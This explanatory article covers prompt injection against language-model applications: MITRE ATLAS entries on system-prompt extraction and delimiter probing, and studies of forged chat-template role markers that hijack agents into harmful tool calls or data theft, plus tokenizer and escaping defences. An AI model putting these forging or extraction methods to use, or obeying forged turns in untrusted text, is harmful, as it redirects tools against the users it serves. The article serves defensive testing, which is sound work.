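# How system-prompt extraction and special-character probing feed later attacks on language-model applications

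## How an application builds its prompt, and the named stages of attack

A language-model application is a program that sends text to a large language model and uses the reply, for example to answer a customer or sort a mailbox. Its builder usually writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's text. The application adds more text to these instructions with each request, some of it written by strangers. Prompt injection is an attack in which this added text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, has listed prompt injection since October 2023 in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems.

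An attacker can try an injection straight away or study the application first. One way to study it is system-prompt extraction, which means obtaining some or all of a system prompt that its owner did not mean to reveal. Another is special-character probing, which means finding out which characters the application uses to separate one part of its input from the next. ATLAS names both, along with the steps that may follow, in which the attacker uses that knowledge to write a prompt, hides it and delivers it. Whether studying the application helps the attacker has to be measured, but it might help because of how an application puts its input together.

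### From four texts to one token sequence

Suppose a software vendor sells an email assistant to small companies. An employee of a furniture maker asks it whether the timber supplier has confirmed Thursday's delivery. Before the model processes the question, the vendor's code collects three other texts and joins them to it.

| Part of the prompt | Who wrote it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The vendor | The assistant's job, a rule to ask before sending mail, and a note that anything between two rows of equals signs is an email |
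| Tool descriptions | The vendor | The names and inputs of two functions, one that searches mail and one that sends it |
| Retrieved text | Whoever sent the email | The supplier's latest message, between two rows of equals signs |
| User message | The employee | The question about Thursday |

The order varies between products. In many of them the model requests the search itself, so the email arrives after the question. Either way, the supplier's email is untrusted text, meaning text that an outsider can write, because anyone who knows the company's address can put words into that row of the table. The question may be untrusted too, for example in a public chatbot, where it comes from a stranger instead of an employee.

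The software next fits the four texts into the model's chat template, a fixed format with markers for each role in the conversation. A tokenizer then cuts the result into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation, and replaces each one with its number in the model's vocabulary. The model's input is now a single list of perhaps two thousand numbers. The model uses the whole list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the list and runs the model again.

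In an ordinary model, the numbers that represent the prompt carry no record of who wrote each word, and no separate channel is reserved for commands. Databases solved a similar problem by adding a separate channel. A careful programmer sends the query and the visitor's search term separately, and the database engine never interprets the search term as a command, whatever characters it contains. A language model has only learned from training examples that text in the system position should usually be obeyed and that text inside a quoted email usually shouldn't. This tendency can be strong, but it is statistical and depends on everything else in the input, and no code enforces it.

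Suppose the supplier's email contains an instruction to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. The model receives it in English, alongside other English instructions, and may or may not follow it. If it does, an assistant with a tool for sending mail would send the invoice outside the company, while one that can only summarise mail would at worst produce a wrong summary.

The vendor can't fix this by deleting every instruction from retrieved mail, because customers want some of those instructions carried out. An employee who writes "do what Anna asks in her last message" is using the product as intended. The assistant has to act on some requests in emails and ignore others, depending on who sent them and what the employee wanted, but that information appears in the token sequence only as more text.

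### Two kinds of delimiter

A delimiter is a character or string that marks where one part of a prompt ends and another begins. The email assistant uses two kinds, which differ in who chose them and in what an outsider must discover.

The vendor chose the rows of equals signs, and only the note in the system prompt gives them meaning. They are ordinary characters, so the tokenizer treats a row the supplier types exactly like one the vendor's code inserts. An outsider who learns of the note can end the quoted email early by typing a matching row, and the rest of the message then appears to be outside the quotation. Delimiters of this sort are a real but small secret, because anyone who doesn't know the convention has to guess among hashes, dashes, tags and whatever else a programmer might have picked.

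The model's developer chooses the role markers of the chat template, so every application on the same model shares them. Many of these markers are reserved tokens, single vocabulary entries that the model has been trained to treat as structural. Developers who release a model's weights normally publish its template too, so an attacker needs to know only which model the vendor uses to find the markers. Whether typing a marker has any effect depends on the tokenizer's settings. One setting turns the marker's spelling into the reserved token wherever it occurs, while another breaks it into ordinary fragments when it comes from a user or an email.

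ATLAS has one entry for both reserved tokens and delimiters chosen by the builder. In the current data file, MITRE ATLAS (2026) describes Special Character Sets as the discovery of delimiters and special characters "used by the large language model". That wording suggests reserved tokens, yet the entry's example is of delimiters that separate retrieved context from user prompts in a retrieval application, and the builder normally picks those. A test report that cites only the entry's number therefore doesn't show which kind the tester found, and the fix depends on this. The builder can quickly change a private convention, but if the tester has recognised the model family, there is little to change and the builder needs to check the tokenizer setting instead.

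### Injection, direct and indirect, and how it differs from jailbreaking

In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application. In indirect injection, the model reads the attacker's text in other content, such as an email, a web page or a tool result. A direct attacker sees each reply and can adjust the next attempt. An indirect attacker usually sees nothing, and the person harmed is someone else, like the furniture maker's employee who only asked about timber.

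MITRE ATLAS also lists "triggered" prompt injection, which a user's action or an event in the victim's environment sets off, often in an agent (an application in which the model acts by calling tools). "Triggered" describes when the injected text takes effect, while "direct" and "indirect" describe how it arrives. For example, a malicious email that sits in the mailbox until the assistant's nightly summary is both indirect and triggered.

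People often call all of this "jailbreaking", and the catalogue used to blur the line between jailbreaking and prompt injection. An older copy, kept online by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, defines a jailbreak as the result of a carefully crafted prompt injection that puts the model into a state where it answers anything. The 2026 definition doesn't require injection. Jailbreaking now means getting a model to override its safety behaviour or guardrails and produce what it should withhold, which an attacker can do with a prompt or by altering the model's weights.

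Injection changes whose instructions a model follows, while jailbreaking makes it drop its limits, and either can happen without the other. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes away its refusals has jailbroken it without injecting anything into an application. The forwarded invoice is an example of injection without jailbreaking. Sending mail is part of the assistant's job, so a model might forward the invoice whether it had excellent safety training or had never been taught to refuse anything.

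Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap when a user types an attack directly. ATLAS lists generating harmful content as one purpose of direct injection, and its jailbreak strategies include phrasing that tries to override earlier constraints. The distinction is still useful to an application's defender, because a model developer's figures on refusing dangerous requests are evidence about jailbreaking but give little guidance on whether an email assistant will obey instructions in a stranger's email.

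### The ATLAS entries

ATLAS sorts techniques by tactic, which is the purpose a technique serves for the attacker. The table follows version 2026.07 of the data file.

| Identifier | Technique | Tactic | Date added | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0069 | Discover LLM System Information | Discovery | 12 March 2025 | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0069.000 | Special Character Sets | Discovery | 12 March 2025 | Demonstrated |
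| AML.T0069.001 | System Instruction Keywords | Discovery | 12 March 2025 | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0069.002 | System Prompt | Discovery | 12 March 2025 | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0056 | Extract LLM System Prompt | Exfiltration | 25 October 2023 | Feasible |
| AML.T0065 | LLM Prompt Crafting | Resource Development | 12 March 2025 | Realized |
| AML.T0068 | LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Defense Evasion | 12 March 2025 | Demonstrated |
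| AML.T0051 | LLM Prompt Injection | Execution | 25 October 2023 | Realized |

MITRE ATLAS introduced the maturity labels in its September 2025 release, and its *Updates* (2025) defines them. "Feasible" means a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise (a rehearsed attack by friendly testers) or a demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real incident. The labels rank techniques by the kind of evidence behind them, not by their success rate, so a technique can be labeled Realized even if it rarely works.

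A main entry can also have a different label from some of its sub-entries. Prompt injection is labeled Realized, as is its direct form, but its indirect and triggered forms are labeled Demonstrated. The indirect form is the greatest threat to the email assistant.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, so a label copied into a risk register this quarter may be out of date by the next. The dates given here come from the data file, which doesn't always agree with MITRE's release notes. For example, triggered injection is dated 4 November 2025 in the file but listed under September in the notes.

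In the email assistant, Special Character Sets would cover the rows of equals signs, and System Instruction Keywords would cover the names of the functions that search and send mail. The full list of tools falls under a separate entry, Tool Definitions (AML.T0084.001), which ATLAS added under Discovery on 30 September 2025. According to the entry, an attacker who knows the tools knows what data the agent can reach and what actions it can take, including ways to get data out, such as sending an email.

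In Prompt Crafting, the attacker turns such knowledge into text and revises the text until it works consistently. ATLAS describes one product of this step in a separate entry, False RAG Entry Injection. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an application fetches documents and adds them to the prompt. The attacker writes a document that contains what looks like a second document, possibly using discovered keywords so that the model treats the inner one as a genuine search result.

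Prompt Obfuscation covers hiding the attacker's text from people or filters, for instance by matching its colour to the background, putting it in an image's metadata or encoding it. In *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, Pape, Mavali and colleagues use the term in an almost opposite sense, for a defence that disguises the builder's system prompt to protect it from theft.

### Where the scheme came from

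In the table, Prompt Injection and Extract LLM System Prompt come from the generative-AI additions that MITRE announced with Microsoft on 6 November 2023 (MITRE, 2023). The other rows come from Zenity, which sells security products for workplace AI assistants. In October 2024, Zenity launched the GenAI Attacks Matrix, an open-source list of attacks on such assistants and their users, modeled on ATLAS (Zenity, 2024).

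MITRE then added much of the list to ATLAS. On 20 March 2025, Zenity Labs announced eight new techniques, four sub-techniques and a case study in its post *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS*. In the case study, an outsider's text leads Microsoft 365 Copilot to give an employee the wrong bank details. The post describes only three of the four sub-techniques. The fourth is almost certainly System Prompt (AML.T0069.002), because the data file has four sub-techniques dated March 2025 and the other three match the post.

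Zenity Labs also explain that the details of the Copilot case allowed them and MITRE to develop several of the new techniques. The sequence of discovering, crafting and hiding therefore began, at least in part, as a description of one security vendor's demonstration. That is a good way to build a vocabulary, but it is weak evidence that attackers generally work this way, or that those who skip the discovery step do worse.

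The definitions don't supply that support either. ATLAS's entry for Discover LLM System Information states that the knowledge can help an attacker craft malicious prompts, and its entry for Prompt Crafting states that attackers "may use" what they have acquired. Neither entry includes any figures. The *Discover LLM System Information* page in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, reproduces the ATLAS text, so it shouldn't count as independent support. D3FEND connects attacks with defences through artifacts, and the page lists none for this technique, so a defender won't find countermeasures there.

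### Why the system prompt has two entries

A tester who gets the email assistant to print its system prompt can file the result under either AML.T0056 (Extract LLM System Prompt) or AML.T0069.002 (System Prompt). The entries differ in the attacker's purpose. AML.T0056 covers theft of the prompt, which can be part of a provider's competitive advantage, so its tactic is Exfiltration. AML.T0069.002 covers collecting the prompt to learn about the application's capabilities and guardrails in order to get around them, so its tactic is Discovery.

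In the older copy at CIRCL, AML.T0056 was named "LLM Meta Prompt Extraction" and was listed under both Discovery and Exfiltration. Its definition included two motives, learning how the system works and stealing intellectual property. Zenity's additions later brought a separate Discovery entry for the same act, and the current AML.T0056 keeps only the intellectual property motive and the Exfiltration tactic. The editors seem to have split one entry by purpose, although they haven't published their reasons.

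It is hard to tell from a log why someone extracted a prompt, because a competitor who wants to copy the product and someone preparing an injection could send the same request and get the same text. The prompt's contents are a better guide. The furniture maker's system prompt has no resale value, but it reveals the equals signs and the rule about asking before sending mail, which are useful for an injection. A company whose whole product is a long, carefully tuned prompt has more to lose from copying, and Pape and colleagues note that many owners regard such prompts as intellectual property, much like source code.

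The split also gives the same act two maturity ratings, Feasible as theft and Demonstrated as discovery. The ATLAS website now has a maturity filter, as Cunningham and Dotter describe, and a team that uses it to hide everything below Demonstrated will see AML.T0069.002 but not AML.T0056. Pape and colleagues call system-prompt extraction easy and knew of no effective countermeasure at the time of their paper, so "Feasible" should not be taken to mean difficult.

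### Extraction by injection, injection by extraction

The scheme can be read as a plan that runs from discovery through crafting and obfuscation to injection. According to ATLAS (AML.T0056), an attacker can get the system prompt from a configuration file that contains it or by using prompt injection to make the model reveal it. With the second method, injection has to succeed before discovery can finish, even though the plan puts injection last.

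The tactics in the ATLAS matrix are also hard to read as a sequence. They are arranged in columns from left to right, but they make more sense as a list of purposes that an attacker can return to in any order. Resource Development, which includes Prompt Crafting, is column two. Execution, which includes Prompt Injection, is column five, and Discovery is column ten. If attackers followed the columns in order, they would write prompts using knowledge they acquire eight columns later. The Discovery tactic, which ATLAS took from MITRE's older catalogue of conventional intrusions, also describes an intruder who already has a foothold and is looking around.

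The stages form a loop. An attacker who has bought a subscription to the email assistant might begin with a crude direct injection and get back a fragment of the prompt that mentions a function for sending mail. The next attempt names that function and gets more of the prompt, including the convention about equals signs. After a few rounds, the attacker sends the furniture maker an email containing an indirect injection. The furniture maker's logs contain none of the earlier attempts because the attacker made them all in their own account. If the vendor had built the assistant for one customer and not sold it to anyone else, the attacker would have had to learn through indirect injections, with no replies to read unless they could make the assistant send something out.

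Some attackers can skip the loop. They can get the same information without any injection if the prompt is in a public code repository or a carelessly stored configuration file, and they don't need that information if a generic attack works on the first try.

The loop also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Suppose a survey finds that applications with leaky system prompts fall to injection more often than others. The leaked text may have helped the attackers. But it could equally be that some models follow strangers' instructions more readily, and therefore both reveal their prompts and follow injected instructions. The correlation would then appear even if no attacker used the leaked text. A test can separate the two explanations by keeping the application fixed and changing only what the attacker knows.

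## Testing whether outsiders can forge structural markers

In the email assistant, a supplier can end the quoted email early by typing a row of equals signs. Forging the chat template's role markers can do more, because the email can then seem to end the search result and start a new user turn, or to contain a second search result that the tool never returned. The wording of the attacker's instruction can be the same in every version, since only its apparent source changes.

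When a forged marker works, the tester still has to find out whether the model responded to the marker's appearance or to the token ID the tokenizer assigned to it, because the repair depends on which it was.

### From characters to a learned vector

Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, opens each turn with a twelve-character marker. Before the tokenizer splits text into pieces, it searches the text for a short list of added strings. If it finds the marker, it outputs one reserved number, called a token id. If the software has switched this search off, the tokenizer treats the marker as ordinary text and outputs six ids. The single id and the six ids decode to the same characters.

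The model uses each id to look up a vector in a table learned during training, and then computes only with the vectors. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the marker's vector comes to signal the start of a new turn because, in the later stages of training, the reserved id occurs only where a turn actually starts. The six ordinary ids occur in all kinds of text, so the model has to infer from the spelling that their vectors might form a marker.

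The attacker chooses the characters, but the tokenizer on the defender's server converts them to token ids. Zhan and colleagues checked vLLM, a common program for serving models, and found that a marker typed into a user message or a tool result reached the model as its reserved id. Nobody would notice this in the logs, because they show the same twelve characters whether the marker became its reserved id or ordinary text tokens.

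### How much a forged turn adds

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) measured the effect of forged markers on the banking, travel and Slack tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out a user's task while its tools return text with planted instructions. The plain attack put an attention-grabbing opening before the planted instruction. The forged version put the same opening inside the model's system markers and the instruction inside its user markers. The average attack success rate over six open-weight models rose from 5.18% with the plain attack to 32.05% with the forged version.

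The size of the increase varied widely by model. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b rose from 0.3% to 51.4%, and xAI's Grok-2 from 6.1% to 19.3%. Chang and colleagues point out that Grok-2's template has only light separators between roles, which may give a forged role less authority. The average also rose on InjecAgent, from 15.13% to 45.90%. InjecAgent is a simpler benchmark that checks whether the agent calls the attacker's tool after reading one poisoned tool result.

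These figures show that forged markers work, but adding a marker changes the text and the ids together. Zhan and colleagues separated the two by encoding the same attack in three ways:

- **Reserved:** each forged marker reaches the model as its reserved id, as it would by default.
- **Split:** each forged marker reaches the model as ordinary pieces.
- **Matched:** the markers keep their reserved ids, but the researchers break up ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the prompt is as long as the Split one.

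All three decode to identical text. The Matched version is there because splitting markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens to the prompt, and the extra tokens might weaken the attack by themselves. The main measure, which Zhan and colleagues call the identity gap, is therefore

identity gap = success rate (Matched) − success rate (Split).

The tests used InjecAgent, with 400 cases for each combination of model and attack type and three to five runs of each combination. The forged block ended the tool result, opened a system turn with the attacker's instruction and then reopened the user's turn. The instruction was to take a harmful action in "direct harm" cases and to send the user's data out in "data stealing" cases. An attack counted as successful if the model's next output called the attacker's tool.

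| Model | Attack | No markers (%) | Split (%) | Matched (%) | Reserved (%) | Identity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
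| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |

On three of the four families, success falls by 39 to 66 points when the markers lose their reserved ids, even though the prompt text stays the same. The Reserved and Matched columns are never more than 1.7 points apart, so the longer prompt doesn't explain the fall. The gaps for GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, both released in 2025, are about as large as the gap for Llama-3.1-8B, released in 2024. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B, an attacker whose markers get split does worse than one who uses no markers.

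Qwen3-8B is the exception. Its gap is 8.1 points for direct harm and too small to distinguish from zero for data stealing. On this model, the attack depends mostly on the marker's spelling. When Zhan and colleagues capitalised the first letter of each split marker and changed nothing else, the attack's success rate fell by 39 points. Qwen3-8B normally writes out some reasoning before it acts, and it seems to recognise the forged turn during that step. With reasoning switched off, success with split markers in the direct harm cases dropped from 75.3% to 35.8%, and the gap widened to about 50 points. A defender who turns reasoning off to save money may therefore change which repair matters, even if the tokenizer stays the same.

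The researchers also kept the token sequence unchanged and replaced only the vector at each marker's position. On Llama-3.1, the normal attack succeeded in 98.2% of cases. Replacing each marker's vector with the average of its split pieces' vectors lowered the success rate to 58.4%, while using the vector of a different reserved token lowered it only to 96.1%. Using the vector of the nearest ordinary token in the embedding table gave 98.4%, so the signal isn't exclusive to reserved ids, which is a problem for the repairs.

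Gaps are smaller on complete tasks, where the forged attack succeeds less often to begin with. On 409 AgentDojo cases, which require the attacker's goal to be achieved after the tools have run, the identity gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. On the banking tasks, for example, splitting the markers cut the attack's success rate against Llama-3.1 from 22.5% to 6.7%, a large relative reduction but only 16 points.

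### The disagreement with Deng and colleagues

Deng, Xiao and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion earlier in 2026, in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*. They measured the probability that Qwen3-8B would produce the attacker's tool call. Splitting each marker into single characters lowered it from 100.00% to 99.99%, while removing the angle brackets lowered it to 0.05%. They concluded that the attack depends on tag-like syntax and not on particular special tokens.

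Zhan and colleagues reply that this measurement can miss a large drop in the attack's strength. Deng and colleagues had chosen cases in which their attack already worked and a plain injection failed. In such cases, Qwen3-8B's probability is so close to 100% that a considerably weaker attack could still score above 99%. To check this, Zhan and colleagues selected their own cases in the same way and measured the probability. Splitting markers into single characters lowered it from 99.998% to 99.860% on Qwen3-8B, much as in the earlier study, but from 95.52% to 55.72% on Llama-3.1. When they let Qwen3-8B generate its full output and counted successful attacks, splitting the markers reduced the success rate by 54 percentage points.

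This is a good explanation of the missing effect, though it isn't an exact replication. Zhan and colleagues used their own forged block, whereas Deng and colleagues optimised theirs with an automated search. The two groups may also have measured different probabilities. Deng and colleagues describe theirs as the probability of the token that opens a tool call. Zhan and colleagues forced the tool call to begin and compared the probabilities of the tool names, so their measurement can't detect cases where the model would not have called any tool.

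The two studies agree on more than their conclusions suggest, since both found that Qwen3-8B responds strongly to what a marker looks like. Deng and colleagues ran the splitting test only on that model, whose family was the least typical of the four that Zhan and colleagues tried. The splitting test result is therefore weak evidence about other models and not a good reason for a defender to leave the tokenizer unchanged.

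### When appearance is enough

The figures in *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) support Deng and colleagues less than they first appear to. Yang and colleagues gave five open-weight models the same injected instruction and varied only what introduced it. The instruction succeeded 62.5% of the time with no marker, 93.0% with a misspelled imitation of the model's markers, and 99.9% with the real markers. When the real markers were encoded as ordinary text, without their reserved ids, the rate was still 92.8%. The marker's appearance therefore added about 30 percentage points, and the reserved id added only about 7 more.

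In that test, however, the system prompt stated the task and nothing else, and the injection merely asked for a certain string in the answer. Most attacks got through whatever the encoding. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to the system prompt, telling the model to treat the user's message as data. The effect varied by model, from stopping nearly everything on Gemma-4-31B to stopping nothing on GPT-oss-20b. Two others showed what the reserved id can do:

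| Model, with the defensive sentence | No markers (%) | Forged turn, reserved ids (%) | Forged turn, ordinary text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 | 98.3 | 50.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0 | 99.0 | 23.3 |

On these models, the sentence stops almost all plain injections but doesn't stop forged turns. Removing the reserved ids cuts the attack's success by half or more. This fits the results of Zhan and colleagues, whose injections asked for harmful tool calls, which a model has more reason to refuse. Reserved ids seem to help an attacker most when something else is already resisting the injection. A vendor who tests the bare model and finds that markers hardly matter may therefore underestimate their effect once a careful system prompt is added.

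### Why HTML escaping is not a prompt boundary

Many applications fill in their prompts from templates, some using software made for web pages. One widely used example is Handlebars, the default prompt format in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building language-model applications. A developer writes double braces where a value should go, and Handlebars inserts the value with HTML escaping, which replaces characters such as angle brackets with codes. Triple braces insert the value unchanged. The Handlebars documentation describes double braces as the safe choice, which is right for a web page.

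In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Rashidi (2026) tested whether Handlebars' escaping is suitable for prompts. Rashidi first checked, without using a model, which role markers escaping leaves unchanged. Escaping alters markers built from angle brackets, but not Markdown headings or role names followed by a colon, because it leaves hash signs and colons alone. It alters only part of the older Llama 2 format, which uses both angle and square brackets.

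Rashidi then ran 5,760 trials on four hosted models, using 16 scenarios such as summarising a document or sorting email. The table gives the share of trials in which the injected text made the model abandon its task and print the attacker's word. In each row, the prompt and the attack used the same style of marker.

| Marker style | Comes through escaping? | GPT-4o mini, raw → escaped (%) | GPT-4.1 mini, raw → escaped (%) |
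|---|---|---|---|
| None (bare instruction) | – | 88 → 90 | 100 → 100 |
| Role name and colon | Yes | 100 → 100 | 96 → 98 |
| Markdown heading | Yes | 88 → 88 | 88 → 88 |
| Llama 2 style | Partly | 33 → 0 | 100 → 94 |
| Llama 3 style | No | 56 → 12 | 100 → 94 |
| ChatML style (the format Qwen uses) | No | 15 → 10 | 88 → 90 |
| XML tags | No | 94 → 75 | 100 → 94 |

On GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, escaping helped only where the markers contained angle brackets. On its 2025 successor, GPT-4.1 mini, escaping made little difference anywhere, because the model nearly always followed the injected instruction even without markers. Claude Haiku 4.5, also from 2025, never followed the injection in either mode. Results varied far more with the model than with the choice of braces. Each percentage is based on only 48 trials, so the small differences mean little.

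Escaping protects a web page because the browser's parser follows fixed rules under which an escaped bracket can never open a tag. A model has no such parser, and it can often read escaped HTML because its training data contained a great deal of it. When Deng and colleagues escaped the angle brackets in their forged markers, the attack on Qwen3-8B weakened but still often worked, with the probability of the model making the attacker's tool call falling from 100% to 46.29%.

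Rashidi sent each finished prompt as a single user message to a hosted service, so the markers reached the models as ordinary text. The choice of braces could matter more on a self-hosted server that turns typed markers into reserved token ids. That is a reason to keep double braces on, even though they don't guarantee that the model will follow the boundary.

### When an outsider needs to probe at all

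An open-weight model's template is public, so an outsider only needs to find out which model the application runs on. Yang and colleagues therefore assume the attacker knows every marker.

Companies that sell closed models usually keep their templates private, but an attacker can often use an open model's template instead. Chang and colleagues wrapped injections in the templates of open models and sent them to closed ones. On AgentDojo, the GPT-oss template raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, and the Grok-2 template raised it against Grok-3, a 2025 model, from 8.2% to 37.0%. The template of Google's open Gemma 3 had less effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from 2025, raising the rate from 8.2% to 10.3%. An attacker who doesn't know the model family can combine several templates in one injection, which succeeded more often than the plain attack on all three open models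 tested.

Attackers can improve on a template borrowed from a related open model by repeatedly querying the target. Deng and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't know the target's template but can observe how the agent responds. They started from 78 public templates, generated thousands of variants and used a search algorithm to choose which to try next. Their attack succeeded 79.76% of the time on average over seven closed models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. An unmodified template from each model's open relative succeeded 54.09% of the time, about 26 points less. But the search looks for text that works and doesn't have to identify the real markers. It is therefore closer to prompt crafting than to discovery, even though both would leave the same burst of odd characters in a log.

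Delimiters that the builder invented differ because nobody publishes them, and they are the oldest form of the problem. GPT-3 was a text-completion model without chat roles, so only the builder's own separators divided instructions from data. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) attacked GPT-3 and, according to Deng and colleagues, showed that simple handwritten inputs could redirect the model or make it leak its prompt. The attack rates are out of date, but a builder's separators still have no more authority than they did then.

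None of these studies compares an attacker who knows a private delimiter with one who guesses. Indirect evidence suggests that knowing the exact delimiter often helps less than one might expect. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, a misspelled marker did as well as a correctly spelled one that the tokenizer had split, at about 93% each. GPT-4.1 mini followed all of Rashidi's bare instructions, so knowing the delimiter could not have made them more effective. Markers can also make an attack less effective. GPT-4o mini obeyed 88% of the bare instructions but only 15% of those in ChatML-style markers, although the markers matched the format of the prompt around them.

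The private delimiter probably matters most when a model resists plain injections but follows the builder's markers for quoted text. For the email assistant's vendor, the equals signs are therefore worth testing mainly if plain injections fail.

### Checking a deployment

Defenders have an advantage here because they can look at the token ids. The check below draws on procedures from Zhan and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues, and it needs no real attack text until the fourth step.

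1. **List the markers.** Build a sample conversation with a system message, a tool call, a tool result and, if the model supports it, a reasoning block. Run it through the chat template and record every reserved or added token that appears. Reading the template's source code instead is likely to miss some. Then add the builder's own delimiters from the application's code.
2. **Place each marker in each untrusted field.** That includes user messages, emails, retrieved documents and tool results. Use the same code that runs in production and inspect the ids just before they go to the model. If the marker's id appears in the untrusted part, an outsider can forge it.
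3. **Vary the text.** Yang and colleagues tried markers alone, in the middle of a sentence, repeated, surrounded by line breaks and in full-width characters, because some tokenizers normalise such text before the lookup. Of 16,415 altered markers, 27.3% still produced a reserved id.
4. **Measure the behaviour.** Use a harmless goal, such as printing a random word that occurs nowhere else, and compare Reserved, Split and Matched versions under the real system prompt. Include a version with no markers and one with no injection.
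5. **Repeat everything after a repair**, with benign text as well as with markers.

Deng and colleagues devised another harmless measure for the fourth step. They tell the model to number its replies, and after the first reply they give it a document containing a forged turn labeled as the second. If the model numbers its next reply as the third, it has treated the forged turn as real. This measures only confusion about turns, and a model that miscounts might still refuse a harmful request.

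A vendor who uses a hosted model can't inspect the ids and has to rely on the fourth step. Some services may reject reserved strings in user content before they reach the model, and Zhan and colleagues excluded such services from their study.

The most common mistake would be to check the prompt as text, because the text is identical whether or not the markers are dangerous. Testing only the system and user markers is nearly as bad, because untrusted emails and web pages usually arrive through the tool channel, which has its own markers. When almost every attack succeeds in every version, as in the dispute over Qwen3-8B, the test can also miss a real effect. The tester then needs harder goals or a stricter system prompt before concluding that the encoding makes no difference.

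### Repairs and what they miss

The usual advice is to make the tokenizer encode markers as ordinary text. Tokenizers from Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, have an option for this, `split_special_tokens`. It works only on tokens that the model's configuration declares "special", and many configurations don't declare their tool markers special. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models and found 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, used by 255 of the models, the option leaves tool or reasoning markers intact without raising an error.

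Yang and colleagues found similar results in a separate audit of 256 tokenizers. All 256 let typed text produce a reserved id by default, and 56.6% still did with the option on. That figure was 84.7% for Qwen's tokenizers, while the option fully protected those from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The tool markers that remain are less effective for an attacker than a forged system turn, but they aren't harmless. When Zhan and colleagues tested four models with a block made only of such markers, the identity gap was 9.4 to 19.9 points.

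Both teams therefore propose a stricter version, in which the server encodes trusted and untrusted text separately and uses a copy of the tokenizer without the list of added strings for the untrusted text. Typed text then can't produce a reserved id, except with a few tokenizers, such as Kimi-K2's, that keep reserved ids in the main vocabulary and need an extra rule. The server has to join the two parts as ids, because joining them as text and tokenizing the result would let typed markers become reserved ids again. Zhan and colleagues also warn against calling the tokenizer's inner encoder directly. It drops leading spaces and returns nothing for emoji, yet seems to work on the plain markers that a tester would try first.

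The stricter encoding has little effect on ordinary text, and it changed no token in 545 ordinary tool outputs from AgentDojo. But it removes only the reserved id, so attackers can still try to imitate the marker with other text. Zhan and colleagues let an attacker search for other spellings, including ordinary tokens whose vectors lie close to the marker's. The best of these came within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of the undefended attack's success rate. Against Llama-3.1, six simple respellings succeeded at most 52.8% of the time, but the search found one that succeeded 92.2% of the time. The stricter encoding therefore stops an attacker who copies markers from a public template, but mostly fails against one who can experiment on the same open model.

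The repair can make one attack more successful and another less so, and an average over attack types would hide both changes. In tests by Yang and colleagues with the bare system prompt, a forged system turn succeeded 46.9% of the time by default and 68.0% after the repair. The real marker had closed the user's turn, while the split marker left the instruction inside it, where the models were apparently more likely to follow it. The success rate of a forged tool result fell from 33.1% to 7.4%, almost entirely because of one model, Qwen3.8-27B.

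Deleting or replacing markers is simpler, but it damages content. Yang and colleagues asked models to copy, count or redact markers in a passage, as a user might with documentation about chat templates. Accuracy was 2.2% when a filter deleted the markers and 59.9% with the stricter encoding. Filters also remove only the markers they recognise. Chang and colleagues altered a tenth of the characters in each template to defeat such a filter, and the attack still did better than a plain injection on all three models tested.

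Role names followed by a colon use no reserved token ID, so filtering the text may be the only easy defense. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for personal AI assistants, adds a label before any untrusted line that begins with a role name, to mark it as quoted content for the model. It also breaks up lines of backticks that could close a quoted block early and strips certain invisible characters. The filter handles the patterns on its list, but it is not documented as a general defense against injection.

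A more fundamental fix is to train the model to keep instructions and data apart. In *StruQ* (Chen and colleagues, 2024), the application passes the prompt and the data separately to a front end, which formats them for a model trained to follow only the prompt. The resulting models withstood a wide range of handwritten injections, but computer-optimised attacks could still break them, though with more difficulty. The front end also filters markers out of the data, which causes the loss of content just described. The approach needs a specially trained model, which a vendor who rents a hosted model can't supply. Yang and colleagues tested released models from two later designs that separate instructions and data inside the network. The stricter tokenizer brought no further benefit to these models, but the training had lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by 11.4 points.

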